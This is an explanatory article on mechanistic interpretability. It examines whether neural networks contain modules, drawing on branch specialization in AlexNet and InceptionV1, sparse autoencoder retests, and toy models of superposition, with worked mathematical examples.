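# Do neural networks contain modules? Branch specialization and superposition in mechanistic interpretability

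## What are features, circuits and modules?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer trained neural networks. Engineers choose a network's layout and training data, but an automatic procedure sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does, and those numbers come with no explanation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares reverse-engineering a network to turning compiled software back into readable source code.

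Neural networks would be easier to understand if they were made up of modules. A module is a part of a network that carries out one function and that researchers can separate from the parts that carry out other functions. Researchers don't yet know whether training produces modules, but two series of papers bear on the question.

Distill, an online machine-learning journal, ran the Circuits thread in 2020 and 2021. Its participants set out to study InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons, one neuron at a time. One of the later articles reported that related features gather in the same branch of the network, which suggests modules. Anthropic, an AI company, began the Transformer Circuits thread in December 2021 to study language models. In that thread, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argued in *Toy Models of Superposition* that networks may store many features across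 shared neurons, which seems to count against modules. The two findings share a contributor, Chris Olah, who was the main writer of the Distill thread's opening essay, wrote an early version of the article about branches, and is an author of the 2022 paper.

### Layers, features and circuits

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each a set of neurons. Each neuron outputs one number, called its activation. In InceptionV1, a neuron multiplies each activation from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies ReLU, a function that turns negative totals into zero. Training adjusts the weights. An earlier neuron excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

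A layer with n neurons produces n activations, which define a point in an n-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. Most of the argument about modules concerns directions in this space.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of curve detectors, neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. When the researchers rotated an image that strongly activated one detector, that detector's activation gradually fell and the activation of the detector for the next orientation rose. They also built curve detectors by setting the weights by hand, based on their understanding of how the originals worked, and these behaved much like the originals.

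Each curve feature has its own neuron, but a feature can also be a direction between the axes, which is a fixed weighted combination of several neurons. A common example comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". Gender seems to have a direction in this space, and there is no reason to expect that direction to line up with any one axis. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a layer's activations are the sum of its active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. This is an assumption, and the theory of superposition depends heavily on it.

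There is less agreement on which properties count as features. In the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. "Any function of the input" is too broad, since it would include a mixture such as cat-plus-car. "Any property a human can understand" is too narrow, since a network may use a property that nobody has thought of yet. They tentatively settle on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and concede that this is slightly circular. This looseness matters because whether a layer has more features than dimensions depends on what counts as a feature. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, describes a layer with one neuron for every combination of colour and shape. A weighted sum of its activations can detect red quite reliably, but Olah thinks the layer has no feature for red, only features for red circles, red squares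 and so on.

A circuit is a set of features in successive layers, together with the weights connecting them, that carries out a computation. For example, a neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars. Its weights from the previous layer make it respond when windows appear at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Anyone who knows what the earlier neurons detect can work this out from the weights.

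That kind of reading gets much harder when a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether some subtle common property might explain this, and found that the neuron responds to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs and to shiny car fronts as separate things. Language models have such neurons too. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, report one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. (The line between one feature and several is partly a matter of judgement. A neuron that fires for knives, forks and spoons plausibly has one meaning, cutlery.)

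*Zoom In* also introduced the word superposition to this literature, to describe what happens to the car feature in the layer after the car detector. That layer has no equally clean car neuron, and the feature is spread over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs. The toy-model paper defined superposition more precisely, as representing more features than a layer has dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. The car example suggests superposition in this sense, but does not by itself establish that the layer has more features than neurons.

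The standard example of a candidate module comes from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Its designers split the first two layers into two branches (paths with no access to each other until they rejoin) to train the network on two graphics processors. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) describes how detectors for black-and-white patterns formed in one branch and colour detectors in the other. The colour branch is a module in the full sense only if removing it leaves the handling of black-and-white patterns intact.

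### Three questions

Arguments about modules tend to run together three questions that call for different evidence:

1. Does each neuron carry one feature?
2. Are there more features than dimensions?
3. Can one function be removed without harming another?

A single polysemantic neuron is enough to show that not every neuron represents just one feature, but superposition is harder to prove. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of neurons in language models, calls polysemanticity a local notion and superposition a global one, because proving superposition conclusively requires identifying more features than there are neurons.

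If features do outnumber neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature, so superposition produces polysemantic neurons. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, as a small example from Bricken and colleagues shows. A model has one neuron that can only fire or stay silent. Every input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each requires a different prediction. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model can predict perfectly a quarter of the time and must otherwise split its probability evenly among three options, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two options, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. Yet the model has not stored A and B as two features, because the neuron's output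 is the same for both.

A formal definition in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) handles this case correctly. It requires that every feature's direction overlap with that of at least one other feature, and that a single decoder be able to recover each feature's value to within a set tolerance. The one-neuron model fails the recovery condition. Polysemantic neurons can also be an accident of training. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on layers wide enough to give every feature its own direction, in which random starting weights still put several features on the same neuron and training left them there.

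Whether one function survives the removal of another is a causal question that labelling neurons or counting features cannot settle. The standard test in neuroscience is the double dissociation, in which damage to one region harms only function A and damage to another harms only function B. Both halves are needed because, if damage to one region harms A and spares B, A may simply be more fragile. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) apply this test to artificial networks in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They insist that superposition is a different matter, since it describes how features share dimensions and leaves open whether computations can be disrupted separately.

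### A layer with two neurons

A layer with just two neurons is enough to pull the questions apart. Put feature 1 along the direction (1, 1)/√2 and feature 2 along (1, −1)/√2. (Activations can be negative here, as they can in any layer without a ReLU.) Suppose an input contains feature 1 at strength 3 and feature 2 at strength 1. The activations are then

3 × (1, 1)/√2 + 1 × (1, −1)/√2 ≈ (2.83, 1.41).

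Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. We read a feature by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching entry of the feature's direction and adding the products. This gives exactly 3 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2. Interference is the error that arises when reading one feature also picks up another, and there is none here because the two directions are at right angles.

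We can delete feature 1 by subtracting its contribution, 3 × (1, 1)/√2, which leaves activations of (0.71, −0.71). Feature 1 is then 0 and feature 2 is still 1. Setting neuron 1 to zero in the original activations instead changes both features, taking feature 1 from 3 to 1 and feature 2 from 1 to −1. A researcher who experimented only on neurons would conclude that the two features cannot be separated, even though rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates them perfectly.

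Olah calls this a trivial way for a representation to be distributed, since rotation leaves the geometry unchanged. How surprising it would be depends on the part of the network. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that one could rotate that whole space, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour, so nothing there favours the axes. A misaligned feature is more surprising where there is an activation function such as ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately and so encourages features to line up with neurons.

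Adding a third feature creates a problem that a change of axes can't fix. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so the third feature must overlap with at least one of the others. If it lies along neuron 1's axis, (1, 0), it is at 45 degrees to both. When it is the only active feature, at strength 1, the readings for features 1 and 2 are both 0.71, even though neither is present.

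Spreading all three directions evenly, 120 degrees apart, does better. Shi and colleagues work through this case for features that are never negative. When one feature is active at strength 1, its readout is 1 and the other two readouts are −½, which a ReLU turns into zero, so recovery is exact as long as only one feature is active at a time. If all three are active at equal strength, their directions cancel and the layer's activations are the same as when no feature is active.

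Deleting one feature can now also erase others. Suppose features 2 and 3 are both active at strength 1 and feature 1 is absent. Because the three directions sum to zero, the activations point opposite to feature 1, and their projection onto the direction of feature 2 or feature 3 is ½. Removing everything along feature 1's direction therefore sets the activations to zero, which erases features 2 and 3 although feature 1 was absent.

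A network with superposition may still contain modules, because a module may contain many features. Olah discusses a coding scheme from the neuroscience literature in which colour features overlap with each other and shape features overlap with each other. If the two groups occupy planes at right angles in a larger space, deleting the colour plane leaves every shape feature unchanged, however many features share each plane.

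### Three levels at which to look for a module

Saha and colleagues turn this into a definition with three levels. They apply a matrix Q to a layer's activations and divide the resulting coordinates into three blocks, one for function A, one for function B and one for everything else. To remove A, they set its block to zero and apply the inverse of Q to recover ordinary activations. The levels differ in which matrices are allowed as Q.

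At the unit level, Q may only reorder the neurons, so the two functions must occupy separate sets of neurons. AlexNet's colour branch is a candidate module at this level. At the orthogonal level, Q may rotate the axes, and the functions must occupy subspaces (lines, planes or higher-dimensional counterparts) at right angles to each other. The first two-neuron layer above has no modules at the unit level and two at the orthogonal level.

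The linear level allows any invertible matrix within a limit, so the subspaces need not be perpendicular. Suppose function A uses the direction (1, 0) and function B uses (1, 1)/√2, 45 degrees away. No rotation can align both with the axes, because rotations preserve angles. But the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (0, √2) sends A's direction to (1, 0) and B's to (0, 1). Zeroing either coordinate and mapping back then removes one function and leaves the other unchanged. The limit is on the matrix's condition number, the ratio between the most and the least that it stretches any vector. This ratio is about 2.4 for directions 45 degrees apart and about 23 for directions 5 degrees apart, where small errors in the activations can grow into large ones. Without a limit, nearly identical directions would count as separable.

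The levels are nested, so separate sets of neurons also count as separate subspaces under the looser definitions, but separate subspaces need not be separate sets of neurons. At a looser level, the search for Q is also more likely to find a split that fits the data by chance, which is a good reason to test the result by removing blocks and measuring accuracy on fresh data. Saha and colleagues score that test with a double dissociation index, which is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones, with negative results set to zero. If removing A's block lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on task A and 10 on task B, while removing B's block lowers it by 50 on task B and 5 on task A, the index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

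In the layer with three features in two dimensions, no choice of Q can give each feature its own subspace, because two coordinates cannot be divided into three blocks. When features outnumber dimensions, at least some modules would have to be groups of features, so a search for a separate subspace for every feature will fail whether or not the network is modular.

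## What evidence did the Circuits researchers find for modules?

The main evidence is in *Branch Specialization*, a short article where Voss and colleagues looked for structures larger than circuits. They compared earlier work on individual neurons to studying small veins, and asked whether networks also have anything like a heart or a respiratory system. They reported that related features gather in branches, and that there are signs of a similar grouping in layers without branches.

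The Circuits researchers' evidence concerns where features are and which neurons connect strongly to each other. They didn't remove a branch and measure what the network could no longer do, so they left open whether a branch is a module in the full sense. Two neuroscientists, Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, suggested such experiments in a comment published with the article.

### AlexNet's two branches

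AlexNet's designers noticed the pattern first. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a first layer with 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels. (A filter is a set of weights that the network applies at every position in the image.) Each of the two graphics processors held 48 filters, and both sets received the same full-colour image. In the second layer, however, each filter received only the 48 first-layer outputs on its own processor.

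The split between black-and-white and colour detectors appeared in every run, regardless of the random starting weights, although which processor learned which kind could change.

Voss and colleagues generated images that strongly activate each neuron in the second layer and showed that the split continues there. They also found the same split after retraining AlexNet, in other architectures whose first few layers they divided in two, and in models trained on Places, a different collection of natural images. An accident of one training run or one dataset therefore can't explain the split. The design can't explain it either, since AlexNet's two branches have the same number of filters of the same size and nothing assigns colour to one of them.

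The evidence from AlexNet's later layers is much weaker. The fourth and fifth layers are also divided between the two processors, but there Voss and colleagues saw dozens of small clusters of neurons instead of one overall split, and they said they might be seeing patterns in noise. They suggest that specialization is clearest when a branch makes up a small fraction of its layer, because the branch can then concentrate on a few kinds of feature. That can't be the whole explanation, since each branch of AlexNet's first layer makes up half the layer and the split there is obvious. The small number of feature types in the first layer may also matter.

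### Counting features in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is a better test in later layers because the Circuits researchers had already labelled many of its neurons. It has nine blocks, each with four branches whose outputs the next block receives together. The branches use filters of different sizes, and the one with 5x5 filters has the fewest neurons.

In the layer called mixed3a, the 5x5 branch has 32 of the 256 neurons. Voss and colleagues found that it contains all 9 of the layer's detectors for black-and-white versus colour. If features fell on neurons at random, we would expect about one of the nine to be there. The chance that the first is in the branch is 32/256. That leaves 31 places among 255 neurons for the second, and so on, so the chance that all nine are there is

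(32/256) × (31/255) × … × (24/248) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹,

or about 2.5 in a billion. In the next layer, mixed3b, the 5x5 branch has 96 of the 480 neurons and contains all 30 curve-related features, a group that includes circles, spirals and S-shapes as well as simple curves. Random placement would put about six of them there. The same calculation gives a probability of roughly 2 × 10⁻²³. (The article gives looser bounds of 1 in 10⁸ and 1 in 10²⁰.)

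These figures assume that the researchers chose the branch and the type of feature before looking. They presumably didn't, but this hardly matters, because even if they had tried a thousand combinations, the chance of finding at least one match as unlikely as the mixed3a result would be at most about 2.5 in a million. More importantly, the figures assume that each feature's placement is independent of the others. Curve detectors for different orientations do almost the same job, so whatever causes one to form in a branch would probably cause the rest to form there too. The calculation therefore rules out random placement but doesn't identify the cause.

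One possible cause of this specialization is filter size, since a 5x5 filter covers a larger area than a 3x3 or 1x1 filter and may be better at detecting curves. Voss and colleagues consider this explanation, but point out that the 5x5 branch has no curve features in mixed3a and no colour features in mixed3b, even though the two layers are adjacent and have fairly similar features. If filter size alone decided what a branch detects, the 5x5 branches in both layers should detect similar features.

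This is a reasonable reply to the claim that filter size is the only cause, but it doesn't show that filter size is irrelevant. Large filters could make the 5x5 branch suitable for several kinds of feature, while something else determines which kind forms there. These effects can't be separated in InceptionV1 because its smallest branch always has the largest filters, but the AlexNet result doesn't have this problem.

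Voss and colleagues also describe cases they didn't quantify. The 5x5 branch of mixed4a, the layer after mixed3b, seems to specialize in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry, but they had no complete list of that layer's features. They also report specialization in very deep residual networks, such as ResNet-152. Each block in these networks adds its output to a running sum, as a transformer's layers do, so one can think of the blocks as parallel branches as well as successive steps.

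### Why would related features gather in one branch?

Voss and colleagues propose that a feedback loop makes branches specialize. Suppose that, by chance, one branch starts with slightly more colour detectors in its first layer. Its second layer can then build complex colour features more easily than the other branch's can. Those features make the first layer's colour detectors more useful, so training produces more of them, and the small initial difference grows. The 5x5 branch in mixed3b fits this explanation. Besides the curve detectors, it has more than its share of boundary, eye and fur detectors, many of which use the same components as curve detectors do.

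The article calls the loop hypothetical and doesn't test it. A direct test would be to plant a few colour detectors in one branch before training and see whether colour features then gather in that branch's second layer.

Later theoretical work supports part of the idea. *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022) studies how networks divide the representation of each feature among parallel pathways whose outputs are added together. The networks have no activation functions such as ReLU, which makes the mathematics of training tractable. A "feature" here is one of the independent patterns linking inputs to outputs in the training data.

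Whether one pathway's lead over another widens depends on depth. In a pathway with D layers of weights, the strength of a feature is a product of D weights. Once those weights have grown well beyond their starting values, each grows at a rate roughly proportional to its own size raised to the power D − 1, multiplied by an error that all the pathways share. Suppose the weights in one pathway are 10% larger than those in the other. With two layers, they grow 1.1 times as fast, so the lead stays at 10%. With seven layers, they grow 1.1⁶ ≈ 1.8 times as fast, so the lead widens until the feature is fully learned and the error disappears.

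In simulations, pathways two layers deep shared the features roughly evenly. At three and four layers the split was already uneven, and at seven layers each of the strongest features was almost entirely in one pathway. The general trend was the same when the researchers put ReLU back in. AlexNet's branches are arguably three layers deep in this sense, if we count the third layer's weights, which sum inputs from both branches.

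*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) describes a related experiment on the same kind of network. Temporarily impairing one pathway early in training gave the other a lasting advantage, so it learned more of the feature. This effect was stronger in deeper networks.

However, these models don't explain why *related* features end up together. In the simulations by Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, the pathway in which a given feature ended up varied with the starting weights, and they note that different features needn't end up in different pathways. Their result would be compatible with a network that put red detectors in one branch and green detectors in the other. To group related features, the feedback loop has to link features that use the same components as well as amplify small differences, but the linear model treats its features as independent.

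The closest thing to evidence for grouping in a realistic network comes from Brokman and Gilboa's *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022). They trained an image classifier that adds up the outputs of 16 identical branches. Some branches specialized in particular classes, and others contributed almost nothing. One specialized in close-ups of the heads of horses, deer and large birds, and another in whole-body pictures of the same animals. Since the branches differed only in their random starting weights, filter size can't explain the specialization. They offer a mathematical explanation, that each branch settles into a state that changes in the other branches barely disturb, but part of it is conjecture.

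Other work suggests that specialization depends on conditions that the article didn't vary:

- **The available paths.** Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, describe training as a race between pathways to explain the data. Weights that take part in more tasks learn faster. In a network with seven kinds of input, seven kinds of output and a shared middle layer, the shared weights therefore grew most, and the network came to represent the same example in the same way whichever input it arrived through. Where the architecture allows sharing, training may prefer it.
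- **The starting weights.** Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, found that the scale and balance of the initial weights strongly affect whether individual neurons specialize. AlexNet's designers saw their split in every run, but those runs differed in the random draw and not in the type of starting weights.
- **The learning rate**, which is the size of each training step. The results of Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice assume very small steps, and Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, show that large ones can reverse the outcome.

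Kim and Lee's argument is the most direct challenge to the idea of a self-reinforcing process. It concerns sharpness, which measures how steeply the error rises on either side of a solution. If sharpness exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, training overshoots the solution and bounces from side to side. Kim and Lee proved that, in networks more than two layers deep, concentrating a feature in one pathway gives a sharper solution than sharing it between pathways.

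For example, with two pathways of 20 layers each and a feature of strength 1, the sharpness is 20 if one pathway has the whole feature and about 10.7 if they share it equally. At learning rates below 2/20 = 0.1, the feature concentrates in one pathway and stays there. At somewhat higher rates, it first concentrates in one pathway, as the earlier theory predicts, and then the bouncing moves part of it back to the other. Kim and Lee saw the same reversal in a small network with a nonlinear activation function. AlexNet's training didn't erase the colour split, but the theory no longer gives a general reason to expect that a feature which settles in one branch will stay there.

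### Looking for groups in layers without branches

If the same split keeps appearing, branches may only reveal a structure that ordinary networks already have. Colour detectors and black-and-white detectors also form in networks without branches. Voss and colleagues suggest that these detectors may already form two groups, with strong weights within each group and weak weights between them. Dividing the layer would then only place each group in its own branch. This fits well with the feedback loop, since the groups would explain which features belong together and the loop would explain how they end up in the same branch.

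To check, they took the weights between the first two layers of an InceptionV1 model, where neither layer has branches, and followed three steps:

1. Replace every weight with its absolute value. A strong inhibiting weight is as much a connection as a strong exciting one, and the aim is to find out which neurons connect, whatever the sign.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition to the resulting table. This splits the table into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by how much of it they account for. Each pattern gives one score to every first-layer neuron and one to every second-layer neuron.
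3. Plot the neurons by their scores on the strongest patterns. Neurons that are close together tend to connect to the same neurons in the other layer.

A small example shows why this can reveal groups. Suppose each layer has two colour neurons and two black-and-white neurons, with weights of size 3 between neurons of the same kind and size 1 between neurons of different kinds. If we subtract the average size, 2, the entries become 1 for the same kind and −1 for different kinds. A single pattern now reproduces the whole table: score each colour neuron +1 and each black-and-white neuron −1, and multiply the two neurons' scores to get the entry for any pair. (Without the subtraction, the strongest pattern would only record that every neuron has some connections, and the split would come second.)

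In the real network, the strongest pattern separated colour from black and white. The next seemed to correspond to frequency, or how fine or coarse a visual pattern each neuron detects. Voss and colleagues ran the same analysis on a model trained on the Places365 dataset and again labelled the two main axes colour and frequency.

Voss and colleagues predicted from the frequency axis that a layer with more than two branches would divide by frequency as well as colour. They built a small image classifier with its first layer split into four branches. One branch came to detect high-frequency black-and-white patterns, another mid-frequency patterns that were mostly black and white, another mid-frequency colour, and the last low-frequency colour. This is the most impressive evidence for hidden structure, because they correctly predicted what would happen in a network with branches by analysing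 networks without them. However, the result comes from only one network, and they say only that the prediction "may be true".

The analysis has other weaknesses. A singular value decomposition always produces a strongest pattern, even from random numbers, and the article includes no comparison with shuffled weights. The researchers also named the axes by looking at the plots, and put question marks after both names. Neurons could be spread smoothly along the colour axis without forming two separate groups, in which case any boundary between modules would be arbitrary. The analysis also covers only the first two layers, where features are simplest, so it provides no evidence of hidden groups among neurons much deeper in the network, such as the dog and car detectors.

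Two earlier papers that the article cites looked at whole networks. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (Filan, Hod and colleagues, 2020) found that small image classifiers, once their weakest weights were removed, often split into clusters more cleanly than shuffled versions of themselves, but remained "rather monolithic" in absolute terms. Its successor, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), reports that large image classifiers split more cleanly than 99 out of 100 shuffled versions. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber searched for the weights that a trained network needs for a given task. Networks tended to use different weights for addition and multiplication, but they learned addition twice when it involved two separate pairs of inputs, instead of reusing one module.

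### Retests with sparse autoencoders

The InceptionV1 counts are also limited because they cover only individual neurons. If a feature is a direction that combines neurons from several branches, a list of what each neuron detects will miss it. By 2023, when Olah revisited the results with superposition in mind, researchers were beginning to look for such directions with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

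In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the same network. Gorton first trained them on single branches, reasoning that a feature would probably be confined to the branch with the most suitable filter size. The autoencoders revealed curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron covered. The results also suggested that a neuron previously labelled as a double curve detector was largely a mixture of two ordinary curve features, so the 30 curve-related neurons may not correspond to 30 distinct features.

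Gorton then trained an autoencoder on all the branches of mixed3b together and measured how much of the positive weight in each feature's direction was on neurons in the 5x5 branch. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, as Voss and colleagues would have predicted. But even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its weight in that branch, and some had almost none. Many features seemed to be spread across branches, which was much more common than expected.

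Curve detection favours the 5x5 branch, but the branch isn't a clean module at the level of neurons. A clean module's share would be close to 100% for the curve features and close to 0% for everything else. Removing the branch would probably leave traces of the curve features in other branches and damage unrelated features that partly depend on it. Separate subspaces remain possible, since Gorton measured only how features line up with branches. In preliminary results for later layers, mixed4e looked similar to mixed3b, while in mixed5b a small fraction of features were highly concentrated in the 5x5 branch and most were more spread out.

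In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) studied the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e, training each autoencoder on a whole layer. In mixed4a, the 5x5 branch had features for complex geometric shapes, which agrees with an observation the original article made without giving counts. In mixed4b and mixed4c, the 5x5 branch had many features for animals in particular poses or positions, such as facing left, and in mixed4d and mixed4e it had features for particular species. Colour features in mixed4d tended to be concentrated in a branch with 1x1 filters.

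Bozoukov also traced a circuit that stays mostly within the 5x5 branches of successive layers. Features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b feed a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which feeds features for white fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d. The architecture doesn't force this, because every branch receives the outputs of all the branches in the previous layer. If such circuits were common, they would be good evidence for groups that extend over several layers.

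But these are selected examples, and Bozoukov doesn't list all the features or say how many fit the pattern. The threshold for calling a feature specialized is also low. The animal-face feature qualifies with around 40% of its norm (the length of its direction) in the 5x5 branch. If a branch has an eighth of a layer's neurons, a feature spread evenly over the layer would have 12.5% of its squared length in that branch, but about 35% of its length, because length is the square root of the sum of squares. The animal-face feature would therefore be strongly concentrated if the 40% refers to squared length, but barely more concentrated than an even spread if it refers to length.

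## Why do features share neurons, and can modules survive it?

Gorton found that many features of InceptionV1 combine neurons from several branches. Superposition is one possible explanation, and whether modules can exist alongside it depends on which features share neurons.

### Storing more features than dimensions

The main toy model of Elhage and colleagues compresses a list of features into a smaller space and then tries to recover it. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n, turns x into m activations, h = Wx. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. The model uses the same matrix to read the features back, adds a bias b (one constant per feature) and applies ReLU:

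x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Training minimizes the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance Iᵢ and summed over features and inputs:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

Two things raise this error: leaving features out and letting them interfere. For a similar model without the ReLU, the loss is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

The first sum shrinks as the model represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. In this linear model an extra feature is never worth the interference, so the best solution stores the m most important features and drops the rest.

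The ReLU changes this because it removes negative interference, as it did for the three directions 120 degrees apart. So two features that point in opposite directions don't disturb each other when only one is active. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive interference.

How many features the model stores then depends on how rare they are. With five features and two dimensions, a model trained on features that were usually active stored the two most important at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

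The smallest case can be worked out exactly. Suppose two equally important features have to share one dimension. Each is active with probability p, independently of the other, and when active, its strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

- **Store one feature and ignore the other (W = [1, 0]).** The error is the average square of the ignored feature, which is p × 1/3 = p/3.
- **Store them as opposites (W = [1, −1], with no bias).** The layer's one activation is x₁ − x₂, and the readings are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are exact unless both features are active, in which case each reading is too low by the smaller of the two strengths. For example, strengths of 0.8 and 0.3 give readings of 0.5 and 0. The square of the smaller strength averages 1/6, so the two errors together cost 1/3. This happens with probability p², for a total of p²/3.

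At p = 0.05, ignoring a feature gives a loss of about 0.0167, while sharing gives about 0.0008, twenty times less. A fairer comparison would let the model use its bias to guess the ignored feature at its mean, p/2, which lowers the loss from ignoring it to p/3 − p²/4. Sharing still has the lower loss until p reaches 4/7, about 0.57. Above that, giving one feature its own dimension is better. Elhage and colleagues trained models of this size and found a similarly abrupt switch between the two solutions.

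### Which features end up overlapping?

The calculation assumes that the two features are independent. More generally, if they are active together with probability q, and their strengths are still independent, storing them as opposites gives an expected loss of q/3. Features that never occur together can therefore share a dimension without any loss. If they always occur together, q equals p, and sharing is no better than ignoring one of them.

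Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in larger toy models, and this is their most important result for modules. They made bundles of features that are always active or absent together, as fur, ears and eyes might be in pictures of animals, or corners, windows and doors in pictures of buildings. Training placed the features within a bundle nearly at right angles, even though the model as a whole was in superposition. Features that never occurred together tended to overlap, especially as opposites. (If there wasn't enough room to keep a bundle's features at right angles, they ended up side by side, and with even less room they merged into a single direction.)

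In one experiment, a model had to represent two bundles of three features in three dimensions. After training, the features within each bundle were often perpendicular to one another, and each pointed directly opposite a feature from the other bundle. If one bundle represents animals and the other buildings, the animal features don't interfere with each other, but they span the whole space. Removing everything along their directions would therefore delete the building features too, and no linear map can give each bundle its own subspace.

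The bundles can still be separated by sign. After a suitable rotation, animal features make the coordinates positive and building features make them negative. As long as only one bundle is active at a time, setting positive coordinates to zero removes the animal features and leaves the building features unchanged. A test that looks only for linear subspaces, like Saha and colleagues' test, would miss these modules.

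The toy models have subspaces that could be removed cleanly, but these contain the wrong features for a module. When Elhage and colleagues gave a model 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed small groups, such as opposite pairs and triangles, each in a subspace at right angles to the others. Removing one group's subspace would therefore leave the other groups intact. But training tends to put features that occur together into different groups, so the features needed to recognize an animal would not usually share a group.

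### From storing features to computing with them

In the model so far, as in the residual stream, nothing encourages features to line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that h = ReLU(Wx). With ten features and five neurons, some neurons represented a single feature. As features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, and at intermediate sparsity the same model had both single-feature and polysemantic neurons. A similar mix in InceptionV1 may be why the Circuits researchers could learn so much from its individual neurons.

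The hidden ReLU does nothing useful in that model, however, and training reduces its effect where possible. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on a task that requires it, computing the absolute value of each input. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the obvious method uses two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons could handle 20 features. When the inputs were rare enough, networks with 100 inputs and 40 neurons represented more than 40 features and still computed useful approximations of the absolute values.

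Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expect superposition itself to generalize, along with the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, but they are much less sure about the geometry, parts of which they found almost "too elegant to be true". The arrangement of features that occur together is part of that geometry, so it is also less certain to generalize.

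Researchers also disagree about whether a related toy model computes in superposition. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 rarely active inputs. It had lower error than a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the other 50, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a quirk of the design. The network first placed its inputs along random directions that weren't quite perpendicular, and a connection that bypassed the neurons carried the resulting interference to the output. Training this network is equivalent to training a plain one on the target ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes the inputs. The network lowered its error by fitting part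 of Mx. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage vanished, even in a network first trained with the mixing. Shi and colleagues point out that these results come from single runs without error bars, but the effect of removing M is large and easy to interpret.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the bypass and changed how training scores errors. With squared error, the network still learned half the functions and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. An invented example shows why the power matters. Suppose a network can have either an error of 1 on half its outputs and none on the rest, or an error of 0.8 on every output. The average squared error is 0.5 in the first case and 0.64 in the second, so training favours ignoring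 half the outputs. The average fourth power is 0.5 in the first case and about 0.41 in the second, so training favours sharing neurons across all of them.

In the trained network, each input used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked this code by placing the activation values for input i on the neurons for input j. The strongest output was j in every pair they tested. Ignoring half the functions gave a loss about 28 times that of the trained network.

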